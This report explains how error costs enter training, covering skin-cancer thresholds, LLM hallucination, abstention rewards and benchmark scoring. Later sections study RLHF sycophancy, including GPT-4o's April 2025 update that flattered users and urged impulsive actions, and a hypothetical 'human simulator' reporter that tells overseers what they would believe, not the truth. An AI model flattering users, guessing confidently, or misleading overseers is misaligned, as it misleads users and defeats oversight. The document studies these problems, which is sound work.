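A developer can raise a system's sensitivity without retraining it, by lowering the threshold for flagging a lesion. *MDSkin-Net* (2026) presents a system for analysing skin lesions that catches 52.1% of cancers and correctly clears 94.8% of harmless lesions at the default threshold of 50%. With a lower threshold, the same system catches about 70% of cancers, and about 55% of the lesions it flags are cancerous.

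In the test images, 19.5% of lesions were cancers, so per 1,000 lesions the lower threshold catches about 35 more cancers and raises about 70 more false alarms. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the change prevents 315 units of harm and adds 70. Sensitivity rises by about 18 percentage points, the same as the gain from the reward tables for melanoma. The match is a coincidence, since the two studies tested different models, but the threshold result shows that an improvement of this size doesn't require new training.

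The retrained model should be compared with the old one after lowering the old model's threshold until both produce the same number of false alarms. If the retrained model catches more melanomas, it has learned to tell them from harmless moles better. Otherwise, the rewards have only moved the threshold, which takes less work to do directly.

In theory, a model that learned perfectly would gain nothing from having the costs in its training. Suppose a developer makes each melanoma count nine times in the loss function. For a mole whose true risk is p, the output that minimises the weighted loss is

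9p / (9p + 1 − p).

This is 50% when p is 10%, so a 50% threshold on the weighted model gives the same decisions as a 10% threshold on an ordinary one. Keeping only a ninth of the harmless moles in the training data has the same effect, by a formula Elkan proved. But Elkan argued that such rebalancing made little difference to two standard methods of the time, Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. For these methods, Elkan recommended training on the data as they are, then using the costs to make decisions from the estimated probabilities.

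### How weighting can weaken learning

Real models learn imperfectly, so weighting errors by harm during training could still help by focusing learning on the cases that matter most. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on chest X-rays and everyday photographs, giving one condition or object 99 times the weight of any other. The researchers trained one version of each network with the weights in its loss function and another without them, then adjusted the second version's predictions after training. They trained each version five times.

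The table gives averages for the test images. The weighted loss measures the quality of the predicted probabilities, and lower is better. The decision score gives weighted credit for correct final answers, and higher is better.

| Emphasised category | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights applied afterwards | Decision score, weights in training | Decision score, weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
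| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Cat photographs | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |

Applying the weights afterwards gave a lower loss every time, even though the other networks had been trained to minimise that loss. The effect on final decisions was smaller. It was clearest for pneumonia, with a gain of about 6%, and absent for enlarged hearts.

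Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing what a network learns from what it outputs. With a weight of 99, the ideal output is 96% for a patient whose true risk is 20%, and 99% for one whose risk is 50%. A network that learned to tell these patients apart would barely change its outputs, so its loss would barely improve. Training therefore does little to make the network learn the features that separate them.

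The harm from different errors still has to be taken into account at some stage. Weighted training did much better on the weighted measures than ordinary training with no adjustment. Autor and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Vanderschueren and others, which concluded that including the costs of errors in the final decision matters more than whether training also includes them.

This is fairly good evidence that a developer should try a new threshold before retraining, but it is only indirect evidence about skin cancer. The experiments used neither skin images nor reinforcement learning, and a weight of 99 is extreme. With a weight of 9, the ideal outputs for risks of 20% and 50% are 69% and 90%, so training pushes a network much more strongly to distinguish the two risks than it would with a weight of 99.

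A threshold also works only if the model is well calibrated. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out that fixed cost thresholds become unreliable when a model is overconfident. If a network assigns a 5% risk to a group of moles, 20% of which are melanomas, a 10% threshold leaves all of them in place. MedUni Vienna credits reinforcement learning with reducing this overconfidence, but developers can also correct a model's probabilities after training. If the model ranks patients well, they can instead try different scores to find the one that corresponds to a true risk of 10%, as Elkan suggests for classifiers whose probabilities are too extreme.

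Keeping the harm weights out of training also helps when they vary from patient to patient. In Elkan's example of card fraud, the cost of approving a fraudulent payment depends on its size. A dermatologist might likewise want a higher threshold for a mole on the face, where a scar matters more, than for one on the back. A separate threshold can be adjusted by changing one number, whereas a model trained on a single reward table has one set of weights built in.

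### Leaving uncertain moles to a doctor

Software can also pass a case to a doctor instead of deciding it. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) works out when this is worthwhile. Its example assigns a penalty of 1 to a review, 5 to a false alarm and 20 to a missed case. Without the option of review, the software would answer "yes" when the probability of cancer, p, is above 5/25, or 20%. When review is available, an automatic "no" has an expected penalty of 20p, which is less than the penalty for a review only when p is below 5%. An automatic "yes" has an expected penalty of 5 × (1 − p), which is less than 1 only when p is above 80%. The software therefore passes cases between 5% and 80% to the doctor.

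These thresholds assume that the doctor makes no mistakes. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, a meta-analysis, estimates that dermatologists catch 78.6% of melanomas and correctly clear 75.3% of other lesions. If a reviewer had these error rates for every mole, the expected cost of a review would be

1 + 20p × 0.214 + 5 × (1 − p) × 0.247.

Review would then be the best choice only for risks between about 13% and 34%. Real reviewers probably do better on obvious cases than difficult ones, so these limits are rough. But a developer who assumes reviewers are perfect will send them too many cases.

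### Who sets the costs

The 9 to 1 ratio is invented, and the right one can't be calculated from the images. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 72 patients and 50 health professionals to set such a ratio for bowel cancer screening. Participants chose between a standard CT scan, which catches 85% of cancers, and an "enhanced" one, which catches 95% but raises more false alarms. The researchers increased the number of false alarms to find when each person would switch to the standard scan.

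The median patient accepted 4,250 false alarms for one extra cancer found, and the median professional accepted 1,250. If W is the number of false alarms a person would accept for one more cancer found, the threshold formula becomes 1/(W + 1), which gives about 0.02% for patients and 0.08% for professionals. For polyps, growths that can become cancerous, the medians were 22 for patients and 6 for professionals, which give thresholds of about 4% and 14%.

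Patients may fear cancer more than professionals do, but the groups also differed in age. All the patients were at least 55, and all but one of the professionals were younger. The patients' figure was also the highest available, and 27 of them refused to switch even at that figure.

These answers probably should not set a threshold directly. In the study, a false alarm meant an unnecessary colonoscopy, and participants heard that 1 in 500 colonoscopies perforates the bowel. At that rate, 4,250 colonoscopies for each extra cancer found would cause eight or nine perforations. Some patients might have chosen differently if the researchers had described the trade-off this way. About a third of the participants who at first accepted any number of false alarms for cancer changed their minds after seeing more about the potential harms.

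A later survey of the UK public suggests a much lower ratio. *Risk-based innovations in cancer screening and diagnosis* found that, when assessing people without symptoms, participants would give up 1 percentage point of sensitivity for 1.4 points of specificity, the share of healthy people a test correctly clears. If 0.2% of those tested have cancer, as Boone and colleagues assumed, that is about 700 false alarms per missed cancer. The surveys had different participants and covered different tests, so the gap can't be attributed to the wording alone, but a developer would get very different systems depending on which survey they relied on.

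The European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology declined to state a minimum acceptable accuracy for skin disease apps, according to *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence*. Cliff Rosendahl, one of Barata's co-authors, said in the University of Queensland's *Training AI for better skin cancer diagnosis* that including patients' preferences could make medical AI more widely accepted. Patients would need to know the benefit of detecting a cancer before they could decide how much weight to give it, and that benefit depends partly on how many of the melanomas pathologists confirm would ever have caused harm.

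## Language models rewarded for guessing or for admitting ignorance

A language model that is unsure of a fact can say "I don't know", but it often guesses instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Developers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues trace them to how two stages of training define success. In the first stage, the correct output is the next word of an existing text, and in the later stage it is an answer that a grader marks as right.

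### Predicting the next word

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model gives every possible next word a probability at each point in a text. The loss is −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually comes next, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 1% gives 4.6. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows, so pretraining rewards good calibration.

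Good calibration doesn't prevent false statements. Suppose a model has to complete "Her birthday is" for a woman whose birthday was not in its training text. Names don't predict birthdays, so giving all 365 dates the same probability minimizes expected loss. But if the model completes the sentence with a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. It could instead write that the date is unknown, but pretraining teaches it to do so only about as often as similar texts do.

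Kalai and colleagues generalise this by comparing writing with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. They test the judge on a mixture of valid statements and random errors, half of each. Any language model can act as the judge by accepting a statement when its probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They prove that

writing error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ,

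where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. In the birthday example, E is 364 and V is 1. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off, so as a judge it rejects every date, including the right one. It misjudges the whole valid half of the test, which is a judging error of 50%. Since δ is zero here, the writing error must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, in line with the 364 in 365 above.

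The theorem also suggests which facts a model will get wrong. The share of facts that appear only once in the training text estimates how much the text leaves out. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because those appear many times. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites evidence of a similar pattern in medicine, with models hallucinating more about rare conditions that have little coverage in the training data.

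These results assume that the training text contains no errors, and the errors in real text would make matters worse. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory included no notion of truth and counted as fact anything that the source of the training text might contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a true statement that was not in Wikipedia.

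### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

After pretraining, developers train the model to give useful answers, partly by using human ratings. For questions with a definite answer, they often use reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing never has a lower expected score. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

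Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, argues in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this kind of marking destroys the calibration that pretraining produced. The 2025 paper reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The charts don't show how much of that change came from the marking and how much from other effects of the training.

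The marking scheme also influences which model looks better. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in Nature, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

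o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it made about 12 extra errors for each extra right answer. Deducting a tenth of a point per error would reverse the order. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini therefore scored lower in the first test because it abstained more, not because it knew less.

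### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. This is the same reasoning that sets a threshold for removing a mole. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) A guess with a 50% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so the model should abstain. An answer with a 90% chance is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so the model should give it.

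Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that some school and university entrance exams have used. Kalai and colleagues add that benchmarks should state the penalty in the question, and that the most widely used benchmarks should do so. The right penalty depends on the use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for a lift. Unless the question states the penalty, only a model that is always right can suit every use. Stating it lets a single model adjust how often it abstains.

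The survey in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests that few leading benchmarks rewarded models for admitting ignorance in mid-2025. It covered ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine marked each answer, or each part of it, as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies from 1 to 10. Under its grading instructions, an admission of ignorance could get 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get 5 or 6. Ten is a small sample, and some less prominent tests do reward abstention. For example, the correct answer to many questions in the bias benchmark BBQ is that there isn't enough information to tell.

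The 2026 paper tests whether different scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows average SimpleQA scores without and with this check.

| Model | No penalty, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
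| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy, the check lowers every model's score, so a developer who wants to top a leaderboard has a reason to leave it out. With a penalty of 1, the check raises every score, whether or not the question mentions the penalty. Stating the penalty also raised all four models' scores without the check, but they remained overconfident. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9, each would have scored higher by never answering.

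### Objections to the proposal

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that the proposal would still be needed if models knew more, because some real questions are unanswerable and accuracy will never reach 100%. Web search helps, but ordinary marking still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. OpenAI also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use to most people.

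Another suggestion is to add a good hallucination test and leave the other benchmarks unchanged. OpenAI argues that one such test would have little effect while hundreds of others reward guessing. This is plausible if developers choose models by their average score across benchmarks, but they can also give extra weight to a test they care about.

Wei Xing, a university researcher, raises a commercial objection in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing argues that users want confident answers and that estimating uncertainty takes more computation than guessing. The consistency check, for example, needs two answers and a comparison, while an ordinary reply needs one answer. A model trained to abstain would avoid most of that extra computation, but users might still prefer a competitor that always answers.

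Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model could do well on tests that state one and still misjudge how much certainty an ordinary user needs. They also acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A person might say "I'd guess the 1920s", which is more useful than no answer and less misleading than an exact date.

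### Training with a reward for abstaining

Several teams have changed the reward signal. The simplest version gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A common training method has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the responses that score above the group's average. If a group consists of one wrong answer and one "I don't know", both score 0 under right-or-wrong marking, so training favours neither. With the new reward, "I don't know" scores above the average and is reinforced.

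*TruthRL* (2025) compared the two rewards and found that right-or-wrong marking quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while the three-level reward preserved it. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) makes the penalty adjustable and suggests 1 for homework help, which implies a confidence threshold of 50%, and 100 for medical diagnosis, which implies about 99%.

The three-level reward can also make a model abstain too much. Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so training repeatedly reinforces abstaining. Once every response in a group is "I don't know", they all have the same score and the model learns nothing more from that question. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap" and reports that it can stop accuracy from improving or even reduce it.

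Other experiments suggest that developers can limit the loss of correct answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining. Moderate values significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjusted the reward during training based on the results of the model's several responses to a question. They report no loss of accuracy compared with the baseline. Their method handled abstention better than a fixed three-level reward on 17 of 31 datasets, a modest advantage.

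A fixed reward trains a model to answer above a single confidence threshold, but users need different thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) therefore trains models on questions that state the required confidence, much as Kalai and colleagues propose for testing. The paper notes that an earlier attempt failed to make models behave differently when the stated confidence changed.

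### Training with a reward for honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and say how sure it is. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains models to give an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out the reward as

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1.

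If an answer has probability p of being right, the model's expected reward is highest when the confidence it reports, q, equals p. The expected reward is then p². A model with a 50% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.25 if it reports 50% confidence and 0 if it reports 100%. Since p² rises with p, the model also gets a higher expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

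That second property depends on how the reward measures the confidence error. Suppose it used the logarithmic loss from pretraining instead of the square. An answer with an honest stated confidence of 50% would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, so the model would do better to give one. With the squared penalty, the deliberately wrong answer still earns 0, but the honest answer earns more.

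In the experiments, this reward substantially improved calibration while accuracy remained strong, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The user or some other software still has to decide what to do with an answer given with 40% confidence.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a small model, with 4 billion parameters, had confidence calibration comparable to that of leading models. The comparison across model sizes used an AUC measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Like AUROC, this measure tests ranking, not calibration in the strict sense. The result still supports the view that recognising ignorance is a different ability from knowing many facts. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can simply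 say so, whereas a model that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough.

### Guessing on the AA-Omniscience test

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that penalizes wrong answers. The benchmark has 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models must answer from memory and are told to answer only if confident. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore loses as much as a right one gains, and answering improves the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Only three of the 36 models in the first round scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth. The highest score was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus.

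Scores have since risen a lot. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and gets 79% of answers right, even though in October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The rest are abstentions and partly correct answers. In the first round, Jackson and colleagues found rates of 81% for GPT-5 on its high setting and 64% for Grok 4, although these two had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% of questions right but had a lower hallucination rate, 26%. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis lists the lowest rates as 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (on medium) and Gemini 4 Argon (on high), followed by 8% for a small model, LFM3-1.7B.

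These rates don't show how often a model is wrong overall, because they leave out the questions it got right. Suppose two models each give 10 wrong answers to 100 questions, but the first abstains on 10 questions and the second on 40. The first model's rate is 50%, because it answered wrongly on 10 of the 20 questions it didn't get right. The second model's rate is only 20%, or 10 of 50. Yet the first model is more reliable when it answers, with 10 errors in 90 answers compared with 10 in 60.

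Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has the best overall score, 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, so the score implies that it answered about 12% incorrectly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the other 21% that it answered incorrectly, must therefore be near 57%.

A high rate also doesn't prove that a model is bluffing. Suppose a well-calibrated model answers 90 questions, each with a 90% chance of being right, and abstains on another 10. It gets about 81 right and 9 wrong. Its rate is then 9 out of 19 (the 9 wrong answers plus the 10 abstentions), or 47%, even though each answer it gave was very likely to be right. To detect bluffing, a tester would need to know how likely each answer was to be right when the model gave it.

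The low rates for Google's models are some evidence against Xing's prediction, since at least one large company has built models that seldom guess when told not to. But most users don't give that instruction, and the same models may guess more often without it.

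## Chat assistants trained toward truth or toward approval

Developers can reward a language model for right answers only if they have correct answers to check against. Most requests to a chat assistant, such as a request for advice on a job application, have no answer key. Developers therefore ask people which answers they prefer, and train the assistant to produce answers that people would probably choose. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defines success as predicted approval. People often prefer true answers, but when they prefer a false one, RLHF rewards the assistant for it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

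### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors and applied the method to GPT-3 in three steps.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers the contractors would prefer.
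3. The assistant answered about 31,000 prompts for which there were no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and its scores served as the reward for reinforcement learning.

Nobody has to read the answers in the third step, because the reward model stands in for the contractors. If r(y) is its score for an answer y, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers y to another answer z is

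P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

If 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake to one that corrects it, the reward model's loss is lowest when the agreeing answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above the correction. The model then predicts the raters' 60/40 split exactly, even though the answer it scores higher is false.

Training GPT-3 for approval also made its answers more truthful. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest model trained this way to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the models trained for approval gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a text, they made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues caution that the method aligns a model with the stated preferences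 of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers.

### How training magnifies a small preference

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases it. Developers usually limit how far the assistant may move from the model they started with. Under that limit, the ideal result of training is

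new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(β r(y)),

where β is the strength of the training.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a mistake 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.41 above every correction, as in the example above. With β = 5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so the assistant agrees about 76% of the time. If 60% of raters had instead preferred the correction, agreement would have fallen to about 5%. A modest majority among raters can therefore produce a strong tendency in the assistant, toward either agreement or correction. If the starting model never agreed with the mistake, the trained assistant wouldn't either, because training only multiplies the existing odds.

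Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, which were then scored with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The corrections scored higher on the rest, which fits the gains in truthfulness that Ouyang's team found.

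The researchers then had an ordinary model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, the chosen responses agreed with the user more often on prompts where the rewards favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This supports the mathematical account, but every prompt contained a planted mistake, so the results don't show how often rewards favour agreement on everyday questions.

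Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. They also calculate the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is a penalty on answers that agree with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would return agreement to 30%. Developers can apply the penalty only if they recognise which prompts contain a false belief, so it helps least on questions where they are mistaken themselves.

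### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the person who asked the question also judges the answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to GPT‑4o added these ratings as a reward signal, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, which made answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

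OpenAI called the fuller explanation an early assessment. Neither account gives the weights of the reward signals or reports an experiment that removed one change at a time. The thumbs ratings are a plausible cause, but the accounts don't show how much they contributed.

Before the launch, the model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations of abilities such as maths, coding and chat, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. No test in the launch process specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its changed tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

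The A/B tests were poorly suited to finding this fault. They measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and OpenAI had just begun to train the model on thumbs ratings. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well on such a test even if it gave them bad advice. The testers' unease was better evidence because they were comparing the model's behaviour with what OpenAI wanted, but OpenAI gave it less weight than the A/B results.

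OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. The model had been validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

The company then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test results were good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, consider letting users opt in to a test phase, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

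In its first statement, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This is a better target than an immediate thumbs-up if users come to regret bad advice. But it is still a form of approval, and a user who never finds out that an answer was false has no reason to be dissatisfied with it.

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

More careful raters can correct errors that people can notice. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, considers situations that people cannot judge correctly from what they see.

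"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they would approve. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and the diamond could be stolen while the camera still shows it. To predict the footage in such a case, the predictor would need to represent the theft somewhere in its internal calculations.

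To use that information, the developers add a "reporter", an extra output that draws on the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?". They train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in complicated ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. The "human simulator" works out what a person who saw the footage and the actions would believe, and reports that.

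| Where the diamond is | What the camera shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the room | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Gone | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| Gone | The diamond | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only the first two situations, both reporters match every label and have the same loss. More examples of the same kind would not distinguish them, just as more X-rays from one clinic can't distinguish knee damage from a marker that always appears with it. If some labels are mistaken, training favours the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 situations, including 20 of the third kind, which they label wrongly. The simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 980. The first sepsis model had a similar problem because its labels recorded the cases that clinicians had recognised.

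According to Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, training a chatbot on questions that people answer correctly rewards it equally for telling the truth and for telling people what they already believe.

One remedy Christiano and colleagues consider is to change who supplies the labels. A trusted person operates the vault, creates situations that would mislead an observer, and records what really happened. These labels are correct even where an observer would be wrong, so training on them would penalize a reporter that simulates the observer but not the direct translator.

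The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who considers every explanation a human could think of. Since a human devised each situation in the training data, this reporter could work out what the operator had done and match the labels. It would still answer wrongly when the system's actions depended on something no human understands.

Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy once they find one plausible case in which it fails. Their argument shows that such data don't guarantee an honest reporter, but not that training would usually produce the human simulator. They say it isn't obvious which of the two would result from training.

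### Strong models trained on a weak model's labels

Experiments can test a version of this question by letting a small model play the part of the fallible human. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this with OpenAI models. They trained a small model on correct labels and used its predictions on new examples, mistakes included, to train a much larger one. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. They then calculated

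share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is a model's accuracy against the correct answers. The teacher is the small model, the student is the large model trained on the teacher's labels, and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would recover none of it.

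Students nearly always did better than their teachers. On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was comparable to GPT-2. On chess puzzles, the share ranged from almost nothing with the smallest teachers to more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. Results were weakest on the task closest to RLHF, which was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer, as a reward model does. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap there.

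Burns and colleagues found that imitating the teacher's errors held the students back. Students often agreed with the teacher on more examples than the teacher had labeled correctly. If a teacher is right on 60% of examples and the student agrees with it on 75%, the student must have repeated the teacher's mistakes on at least 15%. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered a further 15 percentage points of the gap. But finding that moment required correct labels, which developers wouldn't have in the situation the experiment simulates.

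The researchers then changed the loss function to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the typical share recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The change reduced copying of the teacher's mistakes, but on some tasks it had little effect or made results worse.

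Larger students also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier to imitate. Their students had probably not learned much about how small models go wrong, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour well. The text used to train the students also contained human-level answers to many of the tasks, which may have made it artificially easy to bring out what they had learned.

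### Later results on weak labels

More recent work confirms that students can recover most of the gap under favourable conditions. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. On a task of predicting preferences between chat responses, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as research agents, then recovered 97% in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on checking maths answers, but only 47% on checking code.

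The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score based on those labels. A real overseer would not have this help on questions that no human can answer, because nobody could calculate the score.

One of the agents' methods recovered 78% of the gap with the small models but did not carry over to a production model. It estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, then combines this estimate with the strong model's own preferences between answers. When Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Sonnet 4's preferences before the training were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers tried only one simple way of measuring those preferences, so another might work better.

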